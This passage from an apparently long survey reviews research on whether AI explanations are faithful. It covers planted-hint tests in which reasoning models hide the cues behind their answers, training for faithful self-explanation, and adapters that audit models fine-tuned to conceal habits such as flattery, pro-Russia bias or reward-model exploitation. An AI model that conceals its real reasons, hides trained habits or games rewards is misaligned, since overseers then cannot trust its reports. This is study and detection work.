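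In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to make a particular answer more likely later. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to make students say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such answers, the word pairs raised the frequency of the intended answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers suggested that the words had affected their answers, about a third agreed that they probably had.

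Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from general beliefs about what causes what, rather than by observing their own thinking. Their answers are correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. In a study that supports their proposal, most readers of a passage from a novel believed that a description of a messy crib had increased the passage's emotional impact, although removing the description made no measurable difference. Readers who had not seen the description predicted almost the same effect, so having read it gave the others no special insight into its effect.

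The researchers acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that other causes may have mattered more than the ones they varied. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the usual reading of the stocking study, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. On this view, a shopper could be unaware of the effect of position and still know reliably how they decided.

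Finding a shortcut requires knowing what caused the model's answer. Position, like the grass in the sheep photographs, affected the answer, but nobody would give it as a reason. The annotators who wrote reasons for Park and colleagues were even further from the cause, because they were defending an answer that someone had given them. A model that imitates such reasons learns what people find plausible. It will name the true cause when it is something people would think of, such as the animal in a picture of a sheep, but is likely to miss it when the cause is a shortcut.

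### Tying reasons to the picture

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried to make these explanations depend more on the evidence. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, they noted that a model can learn to mention a feature typical of a species without checking whether it is visible. Their system generates 100 candidate sentences about a bird, splits them into phrases such as "red beak", and locates each phrase in the picture. A second model, the phrase-critic, scores how well the phrases match the picture. To train the critic, the researchers altered correct sentences, for example by changing a red head to a black one.

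This can remove mentions of a red beak that is not in the image. But when the bird does have a red beak, this cannot show that the classifier used the beak, because it may have relied on the branches behind the bird. The researchers described their explanations as rationalisations, not as accounts of the network's activations.

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, went further and tried to connect the reasons to the answering model. They criticised the method of Park and colleagues as "post hoc justification". Their own system divides a picture into objects and uses Grad-CAM, the heat-map method, to calculate how much each object contributed to the answer. It does the same for a human-written reason, by measuring how much each object contributed to the probability of that sentence. It then compares the two lists of contributions:

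faithfulness score = cos(contributions to the answer, contributions to the reason)

Suppose the answer "sheep" depends on the animal and the grass in the ratio 1 to 4. A reason that depends only on the animal scores 1/√17, or about 0.24, and one that depends only on the grass scores 4/√17, or about 0.97. Wu and Mooney set a threshold of 0.3, so their system would reject the animal reason and keep the grass reason. It trains only on the reasons it keeps, and also adjusts the explanation model to raise their scores.

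By the end of training, about 30% of the human reasons did not match the objects behind the model's answer. Wu and Mooney pointed out that this could mean that the reasons were unfaithful or that the explanation model had failed to connect the words to the right objects. Their system used about half of the human reasons but still matched human-written explanations more closely than Park and colleagues' system did. However, that result measures resemblance to what people write, so it is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

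The score also has the weaknesses of heat maps, and it compares objects without checking what the sentence says about them. A more basic problem is that filtering cannot supply missing examples. If a model has learned a shortcut, such as relying on grass to recognise sheep, the filter should reject reasons about wool and keep reasons about grass, but people asked to justify "sheep" would hardly ever write about grass. The dataset also had human reasons only for correct answers, so Wu and Mooney discarded every training example that their answering model got wrong. Their explanation model therefore had no examples of reasons for a mistake, such as calling a goat a bird.

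## Asking a language model to explain its own answer

Visual Chatbot received its earlier answers only as text. A large language model can also use the activations it computed while reading the question and choosing an answer, so its explanation could depend on what produced the answer. To test whether it does, researchers need to know part of the right explanation in advance, so they usually plant a cue in the prompt.

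### The planted-cue experiment

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats the question with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete explanation should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this experiment in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some of their prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others used worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. Both cues shifted the models' answers, but the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, often did not mention the cues.

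Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran the experiment with six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

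*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes both studies and extends them to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. The table covers the five hints that added text to the prompt.

| What the hint said | Answers that switched to the hinted option | Chains of thought judged to acknowledge the hint |
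|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

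The sixth hint only moved the target option to the top of the list. It produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, which gives a rough idea of how often a model switches to a particular wrong option after an irrelevant change. If there were no more accidental switches than that with the hint about an earlier conversation, they may account for up to 29% of its 650 switches. The rate of 35.5% would then be too low. The problem is smaller for the other four hints, which changed far more answers.

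The rates also depend on how the explanations are judged. A second procedure, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. The keyword search accepted any mention of a professor, whether or not the explanation showed that the answer relied on one.

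Differences like these probably help explain why Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 after Chen, Benton and colleagues had measured 39%. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the company that served the model may have updated it. The two figures cannot show whether the model's explanations improved.

### Before the answer and after it

A model generates its answer from the text it has already written, so a chain of thought can influence the answer but an explanation written afterwards cannot. A model could therefore mention a hint in its reasoning and leave it out of the explanation it gives the user.

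In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the reasoning with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models had followed a hint, using a keyword search to find mentions of the hint in each.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

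OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases and never in its visible answer. Qwen3.5-27B used them in its reasoning alone in 19.6% of cases.

The search counted words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which a long chain of thought could easily contain without referring to the hint. The prompt also told the models to select one answer and didn't ask them to explain it, so some visible answers may have left out the hint because they were short. Even so, a user who saw only the visible answers would have missed most of the evidence.

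Reasoning written before the answer can also be unfaithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that chains of thought tend to be faithful when a model needs them to do the task, but that a model sometimes keeps writing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), who trained simple classifiers on a model's activations from before it had written any reasoning. These classifiers were as good at predicting whether the model would use a hint as another language model that had read the whole chain of thought. In those cases, the hint's influence was evidently detectable before the reasoning began.

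### A false expert opinion

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied explanations written after the answer. The questions were 2,116 multiple-choice problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a standard collection of reasoning tasks. Before each problem, the prompt stated that a domain expert had concluded that a particular option, always a wrong one, was the answer. The effect of this cue is

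effect = P(answer = X | cue names X) − P(answer = X | no cue)

where X is the named option. Without the second term, the effect would include all the times the model would have chosen X anyway, which was about 22% of the time in the three models first tested.

| Model | Effect of the cue on choosing X | Explanations that credited the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
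| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 points | at most 1.8% |

Eftekharizadeh got the explanations by putting X in the prompt as the model's answer, asking why it had chosen X, and beginning the reply with "Because". In some cases the model had not followed the cue and had actually chosen something else, so it had to justify an answer it had not given. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of those cases, but in only 3.1% of the cases where it had followed the cue.

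The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, or a few dozen words. A hand check found that only eight of the explanations that seemed not to mention the cue did mention it, and seven of these had been cut off just before naming the expert. Longer explanations might have credited the cue more often. The models are also small, and starting the explanation with "Because" may encourage reasons drawn from the problem itself.

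### What an omission leaves open

When an explanation leaves out a cue that changed the answer, the model may have built the explanation from the question and the answer alone, or the cue may have influenced which arguments the model wrote. Both processes could produce exactly the same text.

Eftekharizadeh tried to distinguish these possibilities by looking inside the networks. In one test, Eftekharizadeh looked for the parts of the network that carried the cue's effect on the explanation. The most important parts carried 1.85 times as much of the effect as randomly chosen parts of the same kind, but Eftekharizadeh required a factor of 2. The effect was also too small to distinguish from noise.

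Another test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This changed the probabilities for the explanation's next word by 0.194 on the test's scale. Activations from a run where the expert had named a different wrong option changed them by 0.189. Almost all of the change therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which wrong option the expert had named.

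The main test used concept directions like those described earlier. In the three original models, directions for the named option accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in how the activations changed when the cue named a different option. The activations clearly contained information about which option the cue named, so the next step was to remove that information and see whether the explanation changed.

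Removing the fitted direction had the largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, but even there the shift was only about 0.3% of the shift from changing the cue itself. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels so they no longer matched the options in the prompts, and fitted new directions by the same procedure. Removing these meaningless directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. A more common control, a random direction with similar statistics, would not have revealed this problem.

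Llama-3.2-1B did pass one version of the test, in which Eftekharizadeh replaced the information instead of removing it. But the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions, which could explain why they had more effect.

The explanations may still have used the cue despite these failures. The main test changed one direction at one position, but the sentence about the expert stayed in the prompt, so the model could have used it in another way. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the tests did not establish that the explanations used the cue.

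### Explanations that help predict a model

Planted-cue experiments test for one omission at a time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests become less informative as models improve, because stronger models are less likely to follow a misleading hint. However, Qwen3.5-27B still followed 44.6% of Young's hints.

Mayne and colleagues instead measured simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026) illustrates the idea with a model that refuses prompts that contain the word "bomb" and no others. A user who was given this rule as the explanation would know exactly when to expect a refusal, even though the rule would be a poor one.

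The researchers took descriptions from seven datasets, including records of heart patients, employees and bank customers, and a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. For example, a model might read a patient's description, predict heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then saw a similar patient and guessed the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. In the datasets of patients, employees and customers, the two descriptions differed in at most two features.

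The measure is normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

It is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is therefore

(0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 = 34.7%

Of every 1,000 guesses, 275 were wrong without the explanations and about 180 with them.

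The study covered 18 models, 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors. Every model's explanations helped on average, and the gains ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The larger Qwen models did better than the smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

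| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage remained for Gemma 3, whose models write no separate reasoning before they answer, so access to such reasoning cannot be the whole cause. This is evidence against the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection because a model generates them by the same process as any other text. But another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so an outsider could supply most of the useful information.

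Part of the gain also came from reducing how often the predictors wrongly predicted that the answer would change. Without an explanation, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 percentage points overall, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

### Misleading explanations and harder cases

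Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. Among the models for which they report the rate of such explanations, it ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

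Explanations helped least on such dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. For some models the gain was negative. Explanations from Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4% on the dilemmas, so predictors would have done better without them.

Researchers have also found unfaithful chains of thought without planting a cue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for contradictions, such as a model answering "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" It also reports cases in which a chain of thought gives no false cause, but a reader still could not use it to predict what the model would do.

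Explanations can also score high on simulatability while leaving out the shortcut a model uses. Suppose a detector follows the grass rule exactly but always explains its answers by whether an animal is present. In the earlier example of a thousand photographs, a predictor that relied on these explanations would be right on the 950 typical photographs and wrong on the 50 exceptions. If it had been right 80% of the time without explanations, the gain would be (0.95 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 75%, which is twice the best result in the study.

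Mayne and colleagues took their comparison cases from real data because artificial edits can produce implausible ones, such as a patient with medically inconsistent features. But cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer are rare in real data, so an average over real cases can miss the shortcut, just as a held-out test does. A test for a particular shortcut would need to include more of the cases where it fails.

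A model can also propose the edit itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then ran them on the edited input to check whether it did. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in the success rate. A successful edit shows that the changed words together affected the answer, but if the edit changes both the animal and the grass, it does not show which one the model used.

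### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network's calculation has many parts that operate at once, so a chain of thought, which is a short text, must leave things out. It can still describe some of the real reasoning correctly.

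They first repeated the usual experiment with three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains of thought omitted the hint that had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to those chains. One test replaced the whole chain with three dots, which changed the answer for more than 20% of the chains in many settings and for 60% in one. Another trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

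Next, they generated many chains of thought for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of chains that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the probability reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two models. With tags or black squares as hints, it hardly rose.

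Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many chains are merely incomplete, but much of it follows from the formula. If 4 of 32 chains mention the hint, faithful@1 is 12.5% and faithful@16 is 95%. A user normally reads only one chain, so their chance of seeing the hint mentioned is 12.5%. They reply that if the mentions were due to chance, the score would not rise for one hint and stay flat for others. But if a model mentions a hint in only one chain in a thousand, the probability that at least one of 16 chains mentions it is still below 2%, so the flat results may just reflect a very low rate.

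Their strongest evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(prompt, chain) be the probability of the hinted answer. The direct and indirect effects are

- direct = p(hinted prompt, original chain) − p(original prompt, original chain)
- indirect = p(original prompt, hinted chain) − p(original prompt, original chain)

where the hinted chain is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 with the original prompt and chain. Adding only the hint raises it to 0.4, and swapping in only the hinted chain raises it to 0.3. The direct effect is then 0.3 and the indirect effect 0.2.

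When the hint was the professor's opinion, its indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the chains did not mention the hint. The chains therefore helped determine the answers rather than only justifying decisions already made. In some cases the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Results for larger models were mixed, and for Qwen3-32B the indirect effect of the tags was negative.

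A chain of thought can affect an answer without naming the hint, so leaving out the hint does not prove that the reasoning was irrelevant. But the explanation can still be misleading. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option B, the argument may push the model towards B. The reader still won't learn why the argument was one-sided, which is what someone looking for a shortcut needs to know.

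The study also relied on a language model to judge whether chains mentioned the hint, and its judgments were often wrong. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned it. The researchers repeated the tests of dots and forgotten steps on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

### Training a model to name what influenced it

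Ordinary training does little to encourage a model to report a cue. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, made chains of thought only modestly more faithful before the improvement levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, fewer than 2% of their chains of thought mentioned the hints.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded the explanations directly. They inserted text into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. When the word "secretly" is added to the story, the motive the model gives for Jordan changes from being helpful to taking credit. An explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

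They gave each explanation a reward of

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

where I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions it. For each question, the model wrote 16 explanations, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The insertions were either random words, such as "smilingly", or the opinion of someone like a teacher or friend. Half of the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned them would earn no more than one that never did.

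The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether a model mentions an insertion (M) and whether the insertion changed its answer (I). If a model mentions 80 of 100 insertions that changed its answer and 20 of 100 that did not, the correlation is 0.6. They counted a model as unsuccessful if it always or never mentioned the insertion. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

| Model and kind of insertion | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
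|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, someone's opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, someone's opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

Training worked well on new questions from familiar tasks. When the insertions were opinions, transfer to new tasks was strong for Qwen3-8B and moderate for Llama. When they were random words, it was close to zero for both models. Training on one kind of insertion transferred little to the other. The paper reports one correlation of 0.178 for Llama, but its text and table differ on which kind of insertion the model was trained on.

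A simpler approach did not produce the same result. The researchers trained models on labelled examples to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the correlation between its replies and the truth above 0.5 on familiar tasks. But when asked to explain their answers, these models often gave generic reasons or wrote that the insertion had made no difference.

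Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were earning rewards by a trick. The explanations did not copy more of the question, but they became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention an irrelevant word, but they could also leave out context that a reader needs.

A larger uncertainty concerns what the reward measured. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions changed each model's answers, and they did not update these labels afterward. During training, some insertions may have stopped affecting the model's answers, or started to. Part of the measured gain may therefore have come from the answers changing to fit the old labels. The researchers recommend rechecking each insertion's effect at every step.

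Other proposals would reward explanations for predicting the model's behaviour rather than for mentioning the cue. *Self-CTRL* scores an explanation by how well an outside judge can use it to predict what the model does. *Position* (2026) suggests changing the factors that a chain of thought describes as decisive, then rewarding the model if its new answer fits its stated reasoning. Neither requires anyone to plant the cue, but the second tests only factors named in the chain of thought, so a model could still do well while leaving out a shortcut it used.

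### Planted cues and learned shortcuts

When a prompt includes a planted cue, such as a statement that an expert chose option B, any reader can guess that the cue might influence the answer. A model could make the same guess from general knowledge about experts, without any access to its own calculation.

A shortcut learned in training is different because the connection it relies on exists only in the model's weights. The film-review classifier described earlier had learned to associate an actor's name with negative reviews. The name appears in the review, but nothing in the text indicates that it counts against the film, and a person who had not seen the training data would have no reason to suspect that it does. Eftekharizadeh adds that a learned bias may be weaker than a planted one, spread over more of the network, and not tied to particular words.

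Cheah and colleagues used random words, which are closer to this case because there is usually no obvious reason why "smilingly" should change an answer. After training, the models could report the effects of such words on familiar tasks but hardly at all on new ones. Transfer to new tasks was large for opinions, where general knowledge would suggest the right explanation. We would expect this pattern if much of the success depended on recognising plausible influences, though two small models are not enough to establish a rule.

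An explanation of a learned shortcut is also harder to check. When a researcher has added a cue to a prompt, they can delete that one sentence to get the original prompt back. A learned shortcut may depend on something that runs through the whole input, such as writing style, and removing that could change the right answer too.

Planted hints usually point to wrong answers, but a shortcut usually gives the right answer on data like the model's training data. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same is true of shortcuts, tests with misleading hints will overestimate how often a model mentions a cue that normally helps it.

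## Training a model to report what it has learned

A shortcut is a general habit, and an explanation of a single answer reveals it only if the explanation names the cue. Researchers have therefore also asked language models which habits they acquired in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, which means they trained finished models further on a smaller set of examples. The examples showed a habit but never described it. Some of the models could describe it anyway, an ability the researchers called behavioural self-awareness. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) recounts that models that had learned to write insecure code gave descriptions such as "The code I write is insecure".

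In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments. In one, they trained the model Gemma 2 9B to prefer risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. They then asked it questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and judged all of its answers to be self-aware. The share of self-aware answers was 82% for a model that wrote insecure code, and 72% and 68% for models that had learned to make another player say a secret word.

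Adding one fixed direction to a model's activations, with no other change, gave similar rates of 100% for risk, 87% for insecure code, and 66% and 61% for the word game. This suggests that the same direction may push a model towards "risk" both when it chooses a lottery and when it answers a question about itself. The answer would then be correct, but it would be another effect of the habit rather than an observation of it. The directions for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and each gave rates of only 10% to 22% when used for the other habit.

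The questions also contained strong hints about the answer. They were about risk and safety, so whoever wrote them already knew what kind of habit to look for. A developer who doesn't know what shortcut a model has learned needs the model to be able to answer an open question.

### One adapter for many models

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to report what they had learned. They made 4,760 variants of a base model, each of which kept mentioning one topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make 4,660 of the variants name their topics. On the remaining 100 variants of Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter did not work for a different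 kind of report, scoring 1.25 on variants trained on news stories, where the right answer was a headline.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a larger model and many more kinds of habit. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one base model, each on examples of a known habit. The researchers made 682 variants in eight categories, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B.
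2. Write a description of each habit in the first person, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
3. Attach the same adapter to every variant in turn, ask about the variant's habits, and adjust only the adapter so that the right description becomes more likely.
4. Attach the finished adapter to a variant that played no part in its training, and ask again.

The third step minimises

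L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A)]

Here M is the base model, Δᵢ is the set of weights that gives variant i its habit, A is the adapter, x is the question, and y is the right description. The symbol ⊕ means attaching added weights to a model, and E is the average over variants and questions. Only A changes during training.

Suppose there are two variants, one that keeps mentioning tidal pools and one that adds made-up times of day. If the question is the same for both, an adapter that ignores Δᵢ can do no better than give each description a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. An adapter that gives the right description a probability of 0.9 for each variant has a loss of about 0.11, but it can do this only if Δᵢ affects its answer.

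An adapter trained this way often reports habits that the model doesn't have, so the researchers added a stage of preference training. They held back 10% of the habits from the main training, collected the adapter's reports on the model variants with those habits, and had a language model score each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy. If the true habit is giving very long answers, "I have issues with response length" scores 8 and "I sometimes communicate poorly" scores 4. They then formed pairs in which the better report scored at least 7 and the worse one scored at least 2 points lower. Some pairs combined the true description with a description of an unrelated habit. Training on these pairs made the better report more likely relative to the worse one and raised accuracy on both familiar and new kinds of variant.

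The adapter could also learn a shortcut. Fine-tuning leaves traces of the training text in a network, so the adapter might report what that text was about instead of what the model does. To make this harder, Shenoy and colleagues removed explicit mentions of the habit from the training answers and mixed in ordinary conversations. For each habit that appeared only after a trigger, such as a prompt that began with "Hello!", they added 1,000 examples that paired other triggers with normal answers.

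### Finding hidden habits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test. The researchers built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their habit from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to disclose its habit. An investigating program, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions each model and makes ten guesses about its habit, and it succeeds if any guess is right.

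The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary questioning alone. Shenoy and colleagues report that it succeeded in 59% when it also had their adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter's lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, which has another model write many openings for the tested model to continue. The adapter's raw answers named the right habit at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

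With an adapter, larger models gave better reports. On new variants from the training categories, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for Qwen3-0.6B to 77.3% for Qwen3-14B. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

Training on more categories of habits also helped, but mainly with habits from those same categories. When the researchers increased the number of categories from one to seven, Qwen3-14B's rate on new variants from those categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off. Adding a category of harmless roles lowered Llama's average rate on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the added category biased the adapter towards reporting harmless habits.

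Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model had 52 habits, all aimed at getting higher scores. Over 100 general questions, it disclosed 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it, although the adapter had learned to describe only one habit per variant. With the adapter, the model still never disclosed the aim the habits shared. We might learn from a similar report on a sheep detector that it misses sheep in kitchens and detects sheep in empty fields, but not that it relies on grass.

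### Invented habits

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter often reports habits from its own training set that the model being tested does not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, measured this on seven variants of Qwen3-14B with planted habits and one without. They asked 100 general questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the target habit.

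The results varied widely between similar habits. The hit rate was 100% for a model that put French phrases into its answers when the prompt contained French, but zero for one that switched entirely to French after a code word. Changing only the first model's fine-tuning settings reduced the adapter's coverage from near-perfect to almost none. Across all eight variants, 59% of the answers described a distinctive habit that did not match the target. For the model that switched to French, the figure was at least 99%. An auditor would have had no warning of these errors, because the adapter gave confident wrong answers when it could have given none.

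Kutsyk and Zieliński were testing a rival to their own method, which trains a separate adapter for each model. It starts with a direction much like the concept directions described earlier:

v = (1/N) × Σ [h(Pᵢ) − h(Nᵢ)]

where h is the model's activations, the Pᵢ are prompts from its fine-tuning data, and the Nᵢ are ordinary prompts. Training then keeps the activations aligned with v while the model answers questions about itself. This raised the average hit rate from 39% to 66% and reduced the share of invented habits to 29%. Six independent raters found a smaller improvement, with the older adapter inventing habits 1.3 to 1.7 times as often.

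The researchers also checked whether the reports merely repeated the fine-tuning data. They took five snapshots of one model as it learned to switch to French in response to the code word, and trained an adapter for each. The hit rate was at most 8% for snapshots that rarely switched and above 50% for those that usually did. All five snapshots came from training on the same data, so the reports depended on what the model had learned from it.

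### From planted habits to accidental shortcuts

One of Shenoy and colleagues' training categories resembles a shortcut. It has 98 variants that follow a crude rule in a particular kind of decision, such as always choosing the cheapest home. The researchers generated problems with random numbers, had a language model answer them using the rule, and had another model rewrite the answers to remove any mention of the rule.

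Every answer in these data followed the crude rule, though, while the photographs of sheep supported both the crude rule and the intended one. The questions for this category also described the task, so a program told that the task is buying a home could guess "I choose the cheapest" without any access to the model.

A report of a shortcut also has to name the cue, which may be harder than naming the behaviour. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code that triggered each variant's favourite topic, and it failed on all 100 test variants. They suggest that a network can easily produce a behaviour it has learned, but that finding the trigger means running a recognition process backwards. The codes were three random digits, which is an extreme case, and a cue with an ordinary name, such as grass, might be easier to report. Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapter on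 descriptions that included a condition, such as making errors only when asked to fix spelling.

Someone who suspects a cue, perhaps because of a heat map, could ask a yes/no question about it. In another experiment, Shenoy and colleagues added such questions to the adapter's training, and the adapter was more than 90% accurate at identifying whether a model had a described habit. Editing the input would still be the more direct way to test the cue.

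An adapter learns to report what fine-tuning has changed, so it may miss a shortcut that was already in the base model. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models as new base models, made variants of them, and trained adapters to report only the variants' habits. These adapters reported the older, hidden habits in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the same habits came from later fine-tuning. The models had disclosed nothing without an adapter, so the effect is real, but an auditor would have to pick the true reports out of many invented ones.

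Planted habits may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, whereas a habit that emerges on its own may be more diffuse.

Some evidence comes from habits that went beyond the training examples. One of Kutsyk and Zieliński's models had learned to answer trivia questions falsely, and under certain system prompts it also gave false answers to direct questions of any kind. A language model judged that 420 of its 500 reports described this general habit, for example as a tendency to say untrue things. Independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's verdicts that a report was general, so the true number is probably much lower. The adapter by Shenoy and colleagues produced no such reports.

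### Changes that nobody planted

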